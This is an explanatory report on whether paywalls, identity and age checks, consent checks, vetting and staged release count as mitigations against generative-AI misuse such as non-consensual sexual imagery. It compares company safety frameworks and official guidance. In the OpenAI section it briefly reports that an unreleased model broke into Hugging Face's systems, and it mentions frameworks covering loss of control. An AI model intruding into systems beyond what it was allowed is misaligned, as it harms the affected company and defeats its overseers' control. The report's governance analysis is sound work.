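# Do access restrictions count as mitigations for the misuse of generative AI?

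## What access restrictions are and which harms they are meant to prevent

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio, video and computer code, and some people use them to do harm, such as by cloning a stranger's voice, turning a colleague's photograph into a nude, or seeking help with a cyberattack. A developer can try to reduce this misuse by changing what the model does or by changing who gets to use it. An *access restriction* limits who may use a capability, or where, without removing the capability from the model. Paywalls, age checks, identity checks, country blocks and professional vetting are all access restrictions.

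Developers often present such limits as *mitigations*, measures meant to make a harm less likely or less severe. Regulators, customers and organisations that rate AI companies then have to decide whether to accept that description and how much the limit should improve their opinion of the product. This is especially hard for AI-generated sexual images, because the term covers several different harms, and a limit that reduces one can have no effect on the others.

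### Four ways to respond to misuse

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of large AI developers. Its paper *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* distinguishes four kinds of measures that a developer can apply to a model or the service around it, plus a fifth category for helping outside defenders. A developer could apply the first four to, for example, an image generator that can turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude.

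The developer can remove the capability, for instance by keeping nude images out of the training data so that the model never learns to draw them. Removal often isn't final. The Forum warns that a model may piece a missing ability together from harmless material, and that methods for making a trained model "unlearn" something may be easy to reverse. The developer can instead train the model to refuse, though the Forum says current safety training changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying capabilities as they were. The developer can also put a *filter* around the model, a separate system that blocks requests or outputs by their content, whoever the user is. Or it can restrict access, so that the model can still draw nudes but only subscribers, or only adults, may ask for them.

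Access restrictions sort users by some trait, whereas removal, refusals and filters treat every user alike. A restriction can therefore work only as well as that trait predicts the harm. For example, whether someone can pay ten dollars a month has no obvious bearing on whether they want to make fake nude images of a colleague.

The Forum's access category is wider than the definition above because it also includes limits on what the model itself may access, such as running it in a sealed-off computing environment. Because the Forum wrote its guide about weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI behaviour, only its categories carry over to sexual images, not any conclusions about what works.

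Access restrictions have one advantage over refusals, which is that they operate outside the model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use and concluded that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, removes the enforcement built into the model, while controls on the surrounding platform can persist. But those controls only work if people have to use the platform. People can download the parameters of an *open-weight* model and run it outside the developer's control, so the developer can no longer restrict access to it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, in its draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), notes that developers have very few options for withdrawing a model once its parameters are widely available. Ansari also cites an argument that limiting open-weight models without parallel controls on hardware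 merely causes *displacement*, meaning that the misuse moves elsewhere.

Developers sometimes restrict who can use a model so that they can loosen other limits on it. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of verified medical researchers who receive a version with fewer limits on discussing the characteristics of pathogens. This is *vetted access*, which means giving a capability, or a version with fewer refusals, only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has reviewed. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) applies the idea to cybersecurity, with a scale that runs from promoting access through managing it to denying it by default as capabilities become more dangerous. In the medical example, the restriction comes with fewer refusals, so an assessor who credits only the restriction overlooks half of the change.

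### How developers came to use access as a safety measure

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but published only a small version, citing the danger of misuse. It released larger versions over the next months, and in November 2019 it made the full model available for anyone to download. A staged release restricts access only until the last stage, which gives the developer time to watch what people do with the weaker versions.

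*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave the more durable arrangement its name. Under structured access, developers keep the system on their own computers and offer people "controlled, arm's length interactions" with it. The aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely accessible while preserving access to safe ones. According to Shevlane, the developer must restrict how people use the system and stop them from undoing those restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Both are easier with a cloud service than with software on the user's own machine. Structured access is broader than access restriction because it covers limits on what anybody may do with the system, including filters, as well as limits on who may use it.

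Two companies then cut back free use in 2023, and people still cite them together, though the cases are not alike.

ElevenLabs sells software that imitates voices. According to PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes after 'voice cloning' tool used*, users of the forum 4chan used its cloning tool to make celebrities appear to read out racist and homophobic messages, and the company traced the clips to "free anonymous accounts". It then limited cloning to its paid tiers, while free users kept ordinary text-to-speech with ready-made voices. In a statement that TweakTown printed, ElevenLabs conceded that payment details would not always prevent abuse, but argued that they make users less anonymous and "force them to think twice".

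ElevenLabs also said that it had always been able to trace any clip to a specific user. It presumably still needed card details because a user's account could be anonymous, and a card helps identify the person behind it, though not conclusively.

Midjourney, which makes images, ended its free trials in the same year, just as convincing fakes of Donald Trump's arrest and of the Pope in a designer coat were spreading online. Press coverage connected the two events, but the company's chief executive, David Holz, denied the connection. According to Gizmodo's *Midjourney Shuts Down Free Trial Access Amid Deepfake Bonanza*, he said that large numbers of people were opening throwaway accounts to get free images during a shortage of processors, which was bringing down the service for paying customers. He also implied that the political fakes came from version 5, which only paying users had. If he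 was right about that, the version that produced the famous fakes was already behind a paywall, which had not prevented them. The case is a poor precedent for using payment as a safety measure and is some evidence against it.

### What the developer learns from each kind of check

Every restriction that sorts users needs a *check*, a test users must pass to get access. Checks differ in what the developer learns from them. This matters because a developer can be very certain of one fact about a user and still know nothing relevant to the harm the restriction is meant to prevent.

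**Payment** shows the developer that the user controls some means of payment, and usually attaches a name to the account, but it doesn't reveal the user's intentions. The argument for it as a safety measure is that people behave better when they expect to be found, and that the company can trace those who don't. ElevenLabs gave this reason on its safety page in 2025, when it still limited voice cloning to accounts verified with billing details. In one example of tracing, from January 2024, analysts linked a fake recording of President Biden to the company's technology, and ElevenLabs then suspended the account of the user who had made it, according to an unnamed source in Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024). The recording was already in circulation by then. Henry Ajder, a specialist in deepfakes, raised the same problem with xAI's decision to limit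 image generation by its chatbot Grok to subscribers. He told Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*, that such a limit helps at best to identify offenders after the content exists, and that he doubted even that.

**Registered identity** ranges from a working email address to a government document that the developer matches to a face. The weakest checks achieve very little. Midjourney tried requiring an active email address, but Holz told Gizmodo that this was not enough even to limit people to one free trial each. The strongest checks tell the developer who holds the account, which a card does not, but the developer uses that information for the same purposes, to deter misuse and to trace it afterwards. Identity checks also suit some products better than others. Ansari points out that they developed around large, identifiable customers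 who commit to long computing jobs, whereas a deployed model receives a great many small requests, many of them from other programs. A developer may know which company runs an app but not who is using it.

**Age** checks show only whether a user is above or below an age threshold. Methods for estimating or verifying age are together called *age assurance*. **Location** checks show a user's approximate country or region, and companies use them mainly to comply with laws that vary by place. Developers can't learn what a user wants from either check.

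**Professional vetting** goes further than any of these because it is the only check on users that directly examines their purpose. The developer asks what the capability is for and tries to confirm the answer, along with the user's identity and employer. Vetting is slow and expensive, so it suits capabilities that a modest number of people need for their work.

**Consent of the person depicted** differs from the other restrictions because it depends on a fact about someone other than the user, and that person may never have heard of the product.

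With **staged release**, the developer may not need to know anything about a user except that they belong to an early group. The Frontier Model Forum describes a typical sequence that starts with a few outside partners under strict monitoring agreements, then adds verified commercial customers, then researchers with credentials, and finally the general public. By watching each group, the developer learns more about the model than about the people using it.

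### Two questions inside "does it count?"

When a company limits a feature to subscribers and calls this a safety measure, people argue about whether it "counts". They tend to argue at once about whether such a limit is a mitigation at all and about how much it reduces harm.

Whether access restrictions count as mitigations is mostly a matter of definition. If a mitigation is any measure meant to make a harm less likely or less severe, then nearly every access restriction qualifies, so long as the developer adopted it for that reason. The U.S. AI Safety Institute takes this broad view in its draft, where the table of example mitigations includes releasing a model in stages and limiting the model, or its riskiest features, to users who are less likely to misuse it, alongside better training and the detection of misuse. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from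 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines misuse safeguards more narrowly, as "technical interventions" that developers implement to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. An identity check that locks a capability fits that definition well enough, but it is less clear that a monthly fee does. Classifying the fee either way would not show how it affects misuse.

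The U.S. AI Safety Institute lists access restrictions as mitigations, but it warns in the same appendix that mitigations vary widely in effectiveness and that developers should rely on them only if there is evidence that they work. In the draft, it asks developers to establish that evidence first and then estimate the *residual risk*, the risk that remains with the mitigations in place. It defines risk as a combination of a harm's probability and its size. A restriction that changes neither can still be correctly listed as a mitigation, but it should get no credit for reducing risk.

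A restriction can also reduce misuse without being intended to. By Holz's account, Midjourney did not end its trials to reduce misuse, so the decision was not a mitigation. It may still have reduced misuse, and Gizmodo allowed that the problem might slow down if fewer people could make fakes.

A developer's intentions matter more for whether an access restriction is classed as a mitigation than for how much credit it gets, but they also affect how closely it should be examined. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, agreed that the risk from a model depends on what kind of access people get and who gets it. They criticized developers for making these decisions ad hoc, in private and without much evidence. They also observed that developers' incentives may conflict with safety, because a company benefits from an arrangement that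 attracts more paying customers even if it helps malicious users. A paywall is the clearest example. It can earn revenue and still be effective, but the revenue gives the company a reason to adopt it either way, so its adoption is weak evidence that anyone expected it to work. Kembery and Reed recommended that developers test what each kind of access enables, assess each group of users separately, and commit in advance to the conditions for granting or withdrawing access. They named sexual imagery among the harms worth testing for.

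### Three harms that go by one name

"AI-generated sexual content" covers at least three problems, and for the purpose of judging an access restriction they have remarkably little in common.

The first harm is that minors may access sexual material that is lawful for adults. This harm depends entirely on the viewer's age, so showing the same image to an adult would not cause it.

*Non-consensual intimate imagery* is sexual or nude imagery of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. It harms the person shown, regardless of the user's age or whether the user paid.

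Child sexual abuse material is sexual imagery of children. An access restriction presupposes that some people should have a capability and that the developer's task is to identify them. For lawful adult material those people are adults, but nobody should be able to generate sexual imagery of children, and a child cannot give a consent that would change this. Limiting the capability to selected customers is therefore the wrong response. It helps to remove the capability, train the model to refuse, or filter for everyone, with access checks as a backstop that may deter some offenders and help the police find others. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's table of mitigations likewise mentions known abuse images and non-consensual imagery under training, as material to filter out of the data.

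The table shows how each restriction applies to each harm. No check works perfectly, but the table assumes that every check does, so its entries show the most that each restriction could achieve.

| Restriction | What the developer learns | Minors reaching lawful adult material | Non-consensual intimate imagery | Child sexual abuse material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | The user controls a means of payment, usually under some name | Partial: some minors have no card | Deterrence and tracing | Deterrence and tracing |
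| Registered identity | Who holds the account | None, unless the record includes age | Deterrence and tracing | Deterrence and tracing |
| Age | Whether the user is above a threshold | Direct | Excludes users who are minors; no effect on adults | Excludes users who are minors; no effect on adults |
| Location | The user's approximate country or region | Only where the developer switches the feature off | Stops users in that place, wherever the victim lives | Stops users in that place, wherever the victim lives |
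| Consent of the person depicted | Whether that person agreed | None | Direct | A child cannot validly consent; may hinder misuse of a real child's photograph |
| Professional vetting | Identity, employer and purpose | Incidental: minors rarely qualify | Fewer users, with more to lose | Hardly any lawful purpose to vet for |
| Staged release | Membership of an early group | Delay | Delay | Delay |

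Only two cells are marked "direct", and they are in different rows. An age check directly addresses the first problem. It also helps somewhat against non-consensual imagery, because it would stop a fifteen-year-old from making nudes of a classmate. But an adult who wants to make nudes of a former partner would pass without lying about his age, and the check would have worked as designed. So a company that responds to a scandal over non-consensual imagery by adding age assurance has adopted a real mitigation for a different harm, and an assessor could easily credit it as a mitigation for the wrong one.

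If a country gets a feature blocked within its borders, this location restriction protects residents from one another, but not from users abroad who have their photographs.

### Checking the consent of the person depicted

Consent checks most directly address what is wrong with non-consensual imagery, but they are hard to build because the developer has to learn something about a person who isn't its customer. OpenAI tried two different approaches in its video generator, Sora. It closed the Sora website and app on 26 April 2026, and in *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* it set 24 September 2026 as the end date for the programming interface that let other software use the model. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*, the company attributed the closure to a need for focus and the demand for computing power. Sora's permissions therefore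 no longer protect anybody, but they are still a precedent for designing consent checks.

OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) described a feature called characters, formerly known as cameos. People consented to being depicted by recording their own appearance and voice and choosing which other users could put that likeness in a video. They could withdraw this consent at any time. They could also see, delete or report any video that included their character, including other people's unpublished drafts.

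By March 2026 there was a second route, which OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) described to users. They could upload photographs of family and friends and turn them into video after attesting that the people in them had agreed. This check relies on the user's word about somebody else's consent, and the users with the most reason to lie are the ones it is meant to stop. OpenAI seems to have recognized that it was weaker than the check for characters, because it put these videos under stricter content rules than videos with characters, and applied still stricter rules where the photograph included children or young-looking people.

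Sora illustrates well how a consent check can work, but it is a weak test of whether such checks reduce sexual abuse, because OpenAI also tried to block sexual material for every user by examining both requests and finished videos. If Sora produced few sexual videos of real people, either the filter or the permissions could be the reason. Some people, such as the dead, also cannot give permission. After users made what OpenAI called "disrespectful depictions" of Martin Luther King Jr., the company temporarily blocked his likeness altogether, according to CBS News.

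Evidence from voice cloning suggests that the weaker design is the common one. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests consumer products, examined products from six companies in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* and found that four had failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. It called for a technical mechanism to confirm the speaker's consent. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), those four companies required the investigators only to tick a box, or make a similar declaration, that they had the right to clone the voice. ElevenLabs, one of the four, had begun requiring payment for cloning two years earlier, so it had the user's billing details, but its only evidence of the speaker's consent was a box the user had ticked.

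## What safety frameworks and official guidance accept as a mitigation

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which risks it assesses and which mitigations it then applies. Most large AI developers have one, and they usually call the mitigations "safeguards". METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The report defines deployment mitigations as "access and model-level measures" that prevent unauthorized use of a model's dangerous capabilities. A later edition, which covers twelve companies, keeps access in the definition.

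On paper, then, access restrictions count as mitigations. But companies' policies mainly address weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control, and they differ on what an access restriction has to achieve. An assessor who finds "access" on a company's list of safeguards still needs to know which harm the company had in mind, what proof it promised, and whether it meant the restriction to work without other protections. METR notes that there is no agreed way to determine an acceptable level of risk, so each developer decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough.

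### OpenAI

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and the "Critical" threshold if it could open an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that is High in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. It requires only security controls for a model that is High in self-improvement, so access restrictions for users matter mostly in the other two areas.

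OpenAI lists three claims it could make to show that malicious users won't cause severe harm with a model. It could claim that they can't draw out the model's dangerous capability, for instance because the model reliably refuses. It could claim that monitoring will stop or catch them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. Or it could claim, under the heading "Trust-based Access", that the people given access won't use the model in a way that risks severe harm.

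That last claim is harder to support than it may look, because it is about what the admitted users will do. If OpenAI let in only paying customers, it would have to argue that paying customers don't build weapons, and a payment record is not evidence of that. Reviewing a customer's identity, employer and purpose could support the claim. OpenAI accepts access restrictions as safeguards, but its wording fits *vetted access* much better than a paywall.

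OpenAI first identifies how a release could lead to severe harm, then matches safeguards to each path to harm. It also chooses how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level the safeguard must reach. The results go into a Safeguards Report, along with an estimate of the remaining risk and any notable limitations of the evidence. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI may ask outsiders to test the safeguards, but it decides when that is warranted. It promises to publish information about the safeguards for models beyond the High threshold, possibly in summary or with parts removed.

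None of these steps rules out relying on access restrictions alone. If the Safety Advisory Group were confident that a small set of customers would never misuse a model, it could recommend release to them on that basis. OpenAI's more recent descriptions of its practice tend to favor combining safeguards. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several layers of protection that reduce dependence on any one safeguard.

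Under its safety framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements in an area of risk if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The reasoning is that people could get the same capability elsewhere. An assessor could apply the same reasoning to an image generator, although OpenAI wrote the provision only for its tracked categories.

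Version 2 may soon be replaced. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI had found that Astra, a model in development, might be Critical in cybersecurity, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, emphasised monitoring and containing models during training. The rewrite may therefore focus more on controlling models than on deciding who can use them.

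OpenAI was still using the old version two weeks later. *Path to Astra*, which confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, links to the framework of April 2025, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement since. But that framework, version 2, has no standard for safeguards at the Critical level. In it, OpenAI promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified such a standard, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The September post has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require, so OpenAI seems to have set its requirements outside the framework.

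In November, OpenAI released another Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers, CNA reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI is therefore restricting access at the level where its published framework doesn't say what a restriction must achieve.

### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, sets four thresholds: AI systems that significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, systems that could replace the rare experts needed for novel weapons, systems in sensitive positions that could commit sabotage, and systems that automate research. The policy lists access controls for users under the first threshold. They carry over to the second, where Anthropic promises protections at least as strong. The policy has no separate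 threshold for cyberattacks.

Anthropic lists access controls alongside filters, which it calls classifier guards, and red-teaming, in which people attack the safeguards to find weaknesses. The access controls are for trusted users who are exempt from the filters. In an October 2024 plan still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) called vetting these users a "compensating control", meaning that it would make up for the safeguards the company adjusted. Anthropic would judge a partner's overall trustworthiness and whether the intended use was beneficial.

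A vetted version with weaker filters adds risk compared with the standard product, because some people can now do more. Vetting can only keep that increase small. An assessor who credits the company for its filters and then gives it more credit for the access controls would be treating those controls as extra protection, even though they exist because some users are exempt from the filters.

Anthropic also makes recommendations for the whole industry. For the first weapons threshold, it says a developer should make a strong argument that its products won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require restrictions on the model's behaviour or quick detection of violations, with a strong case that people can't reliably get around them, as well as precautions against theft of the model. These recommendations don't include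 limits on who the users are, although Anthropic's own plan does. This suggests that Anthropic sees vetting as a way to manage exceptions safely and relies on other measures for the main protection.

Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, which must discuss how effective the mitigations are and estimate the remaining risk. Anthropic must get an outside review if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the company withholds information from it that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review.

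*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, counts access controls among the protections that Anthropic promises to keep whatever its competitors do. The analysis covers the February version of the policy, and version 3.4 keeps the commitment. But Anthropic reserves the right to change the specifics as long as the protections stay equally robust, so it could replace access controls with something else and still keep its promise.

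### xAI

xAI's framework is the most relevant one for sexual imagery, because xAI makes Grok, the chatbot whose image generation it limited to subscribers in January 2026. xAI (2026) put its current framework into effect on 30 June. The framework covers four areas: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), offensive cybersecurity, loss of control over AI systems, and harmful manipulation.

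xAI names access restrictions twice, both times as things it "may" do to keep risks acceptable. It may use "tiered availability", so that only a limited set of trusted parties, partners and government agencies get a model's full functionality. It may also set different controls for different types of user, such as consumers on a mobile app and "sophisticated businesses". In an earlier version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the company had also reserved the right to let some vetted, highly trusted users receive answers that its models would otherwise refuse.

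These passages are loose enough to cover almost any limit. A paid tier is a form of tiered availability, and a business account is a type of user. So xAI could accurately say that its framework recognises tiers as a way to mitigate risk. It would be much harder to show that the framework requires that a tier actually reduce risk.

The document's separate section on safety mitigations lists the safeguards xAI continues to design and deploy against malicious use: training the model to refuse, instructions that enforce its refusal policy, and filters for weapons topics. The list doesn't include access tiers. xAI promises to assess the residual risk before a public release, considering whether its safeguards are sufficient and leaving a margin of safety. It doesn't describe a test for an access restriction or say whether a restriction could be enough by itself. It also says it may revoke the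 accounts of people involved in a serious incident, which limits access only after somebody has misused the system.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.0, September 2025), the edition that METR compared, defines critical capability levels for misuse involving weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, as well as for dangers from AI research and from models that might resist control. When a model reaches one of the misuse levels, the company develops a set of safeguards, such as user verification, safety training, monitoring, account moderation and fixing weaknesses as they are found. It then tests how robust the safeguards are and makes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A governance body within the company must approve the case before general release. User verification contributes to the safety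 case, but the framework sets no separate standard for it.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), which covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, gives access restrictions a different role. Meta would release a model whose risk is moderate. If the risk is high, it would withhold the model and limit access to a core research team while it looked for mitigations that reduce the risk to moderate. If the risk is critical, it would stop development and limit access to a small number of experts.

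Meta planned to restrict access until it had a model that was safe to release. Under this approach, a company can't release a dangerous capability to selected customers and count the selection as a mitigation. This may be partly because Meta releases open-weight models and can't choose who uses them. Both companies revise their frameworks, so an assessor should check for a newer edition before quoting either.

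### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers can choose to sign it as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta declined to sign the Code.

The Code lists staged access as an example of a safety mitigation. A developer can limit API access to vetted users, widen access gradually as it learns from monitoring, or withhold the model's parameters at first. Other examples include cleaning the training data, filtering requests and outputs, and training the model to refuse. Signatories must choose appropriate mitigations that withstand attempts to defeat them, taking into account how they release the model.

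The Code doesn't say whether staged access must come with a filter. The developer must show that the systemic risks are acceptable with all its mitigations in place, and must describe those mitigations and their limitations to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. This gives the regulator something to check, which the company frameworks mostly don't. The Code gives little support for counting a paywall as a mitigation, because its examples involve vetting users or learning from early ones, and charging a fee does neither.

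The Code has already influenced how companies write their frameworks. xAI cites it by name and covers identifying, analysing and accepting systemic risks in the Code's order. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same sequence of headings. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how its practices align with the Code and with California's law on frontier AI, while keeping the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is an example document for an imaginary developer, drawn mainly from the Code and free for anyone to copy. Because companies can now follow a common template, having the right headings is weak evidence that a company has tested its restrictions.

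### American, British and industry guidance

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote voluntary guidance on misuse called NIST AI 800-1. The guidance was still a draft in June 2025, when the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The draft described earlier lists access restrictions as mitigations, but under it a developer should have evidence that they work before estimating the residual risk. A developer therefore can't lower its risk estimate because of a restriction that nobody has tested. The institute doesn't require developers to combine access restrictions with filters, but if a developer uses only a restriction, all its evidence must be about that restriction.

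UK AISI's principles are better suited to judging an individual measure. UK AISI counts controls on who can use a system as a type of safeguard, and gives customer verification and bans on malicious accounts as examples. It then asks the developer to go through five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which kinds of attacker they must withstand.
2. Set out the safeguards meant to achieve this.
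3. Gather evidence on whether they do.
4. Plan how to keep assessing them after release.
5. Justify the conclusion that the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

Suppose a developer limits an image generator to subscribers and offers this as a safeguard against non-consensual intimate imagery. In the first step, it would state a requirement such as "users cannot make nude images of real people who have not agreed". Its plan would list the subscription as the only safeguard. When it gathers evidence, its testers would subscribe, as the developer wants customers to do, and gain access to the image generator. The subscription does not stop anyone willing to pay, so it fails the requirement.

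The developer could fall back on a weaker requirement, such as that fewer people will attempt misuse. That may well be true, but testers can't show it. The developer would need to count misuse before and after the change and check that the offenders hadn't moved to another product. Stating the weaker requirement at the start would have made clear how little the subscription was supposed to do.

The Frontier Model Forum's guide treats access restrictions as a full category of mitigation, like the others listed earlier. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all members of the Forum, so the guide shows that this classification is uncontroversial among large developers, though it is not evidence that the restrictions work. The guide describes measures that companies can take but does not require them.

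### Deciding in advance who may have what

The Access Assessment Matrix, a 2024 proposal, would give fewer people access to models with higher assessed risk. Kembery and Reed's recommendations of the same year, described earlier, have a similar purpose. Developers would commit in advance to the conditions for granting and withdrawing access.

Such a commitment would make access restrictions much easier to judge. An assessor could compare who received a capability with who the company had said should receive it. If a company announced a paywall the day after a scandal, the assessor could check whether the company had planned it beforehand.

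No company appears to have adopted the matrix. Meta's 2025 framework comes closest because it links three levels of risk to three sizes of audience, though it has nothing between a core research team and full release. OpenAI sets risk thresholds but chooses safeguards, including which customers get access, separately for each release. Anthropic mentions trusted users but doesn't publish a schedule of who qualifies for what. xAI says it may use tiers but doesn't say which level of risk leads to which tier.

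A company can announce a schedule for changing access to a model, together with a rule for revising that schedule. The rule addresses a reasonable objection to fixed schedules: developers learn about a model as people use it, and an early estimate that turned out to be wrong could keep a useful tool from hospitals or security teams for months. If the company announces neither a schedule nor a rule, outsiders can't tell whether a change in access followed from a change in risk.

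### Where sexual imagery falls

All five company frameworks leave sexual imagery outside their main risk categories.

xAI might have been expected to include it. Its current framework took effect about five months after it put Grok's image generation behind a subscription, but sexual imagery is not one of its four areas, and the filter in its list of safeguards is for weapons topics. xAI does leave room for more. It says that it may identify and assess other risks, and that systemic harms can affect fundamental rights. This allows xAI to bring sexual imagery into the framework but doesn't oblige it to.

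xAI's rules on the subject are in its acceptable use policy instead, which forbids users to depict real people pornographically or to sexualise children. A usage policy is a set of rules for customers. The company can enforce it by closing accounts, but the policy sets no level of misuse that triggers stronger safeguards, and no proof that the company must produce before launching a feature.

OpenAI's framework excludes sexual imagery because it counts a harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. An image generator could have thousands of victims, but it would meet the first part of that definition only if sexual humiliation counted as grave injury, and OpenAI gives no sign that it does. Sexual imagery instead falls under OpenAI's broader safety work, which the company says addresses many harms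 below the threshold. OpenAI treats political persuasion similarly, having removed it from the framework in 2025 and left it to its rules for model behaviour, its usage policies and its investigations of misuse. The *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't cover sexual imagery either, since its risk tiers are for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

Anthropic uses its framework only for catastrophic risks, meaning threats to human existence or the stability of global systems, and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and research on social effects. Google DeepMind's and Meta's risk categories don't include sexual imagery either, and both companies deal with it in their rules for users.

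Companies have a decent reason to limit these policies to a few extreme dangers. If a policy that can halt a model's development covered more, the company would be invoking it constantly. But this leaves the harms people already suffer to the weaker kind of document. A company may have to present evidence to a committee before it lets a model refuse a biologist less often, yet need no evidence under its framework to announce that requiring a subscription will protect women from fake nudes.

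Official guidance covers more kinds of misuse than the safety frameworks do. The EU Code's four specified systemic risks are nearly the same as xAI's four areas, but an appendix also lists child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images as examples of risks that signatories should consider. A signatory could still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. The U.S. AI Safety Institute includes both harms in its table of mitigations. Developers can apply UK AISI's five steps to any misuse they choose to state as a requirement.

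An assessor can't use compliance with a company's framework as evidence that an access restriction reduces sexual abuse, because a company can comply without checking whether the restriction does this. But the framework's omission of sexual abuse doesn't show that the restriction is ineffective.

The assessor can still adapt the standard that a company uses for weapons. OpenAI's version would become that the people who get access are not going to use the feature to make sexual images of someone without consent. A developer that relies only on an access restriction should be able to defend that claim. If it can't, it needs to show that something else, such as a filter, stops users with access from making these images.

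The table compares the documents. "Outside" means that sexual imagery isn't one of the risks the document is about.

| Document | How access restrictions appear | Main risks covered | Evidence asked for | Can access stand alone? | Sexual imagery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025; rewrite announced) | "Trust-based Access", one of three possible claims about malicious users | Severe harm from biological, chemical and cyber misuse, and from AI self-improvement | A measure and a required level for each safeguard, plus residual risk | Nothing rules it out; current practice is layered | Outside |
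| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Controls for trusted users exempt from filters | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Regular reports on effectiveness and remaining risk | No, part of a package with filters and red-teaming | Outside |
| xAI (June 2026) | Tiers and limits by type of user, which xAI "may" apply | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Acceptable overall risk with a safety margin; no separate test for access | Not stated | Outside, though xAI may add risks |
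| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | User verification, one example among several | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, loss of control | Robustness tests and an approved safety case | Listed beside other safeguards | Outside |
| Meta (2025) | Access for a small internal group while Meta withholds release | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Mitigations that bring the risk down to moderate | Only in place of release | Outside |
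| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Staged access and vetted users | Four specified systemic risks, plus any others the developer identifies | Robustness under attack, and an account to the AI Office | No fixed rule; overall risk must be acceptable | An example to consider |
| NIST AI 800-1 (draft, 2025) | Staged release and limits on risky users | Misuse in general | Evidence that a mitigation works before relying on it | No fixed rule | Named in the table of mitigations |
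| UK AISI's principles | Customer verification and account bans | Whatever misuse the developer states | Five steps, including assessment after release | Depends on the stated requirement | Covered if the developer states it |
| Frontier Model Forum's guide | One category of mitigation | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous AI behaviour | None imposed | One category among several | Outside |

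## How outside raters score access restrictions

SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute and Common Sense Media rate AI companies or their products, but none of them scores access restrictions separately. A paywall or an age check can affect their ratings only as part of a broader factor, such as a company's written commitments or a tester's experience of the product. An assessor relying on one of these ratings has to work out whether the rater took the restriction into account.

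### SaferAI's scores for written commitments

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, rates safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and Cohere, which makes language models for businesses, came last with 8%. The median was 18%, and xAI got 16%.

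These scores look very low, partly because the researchers chose an aspirational standard. They calculated that a company could reach 51% by copying the best provision any of the twelve had adopted for each criterion.

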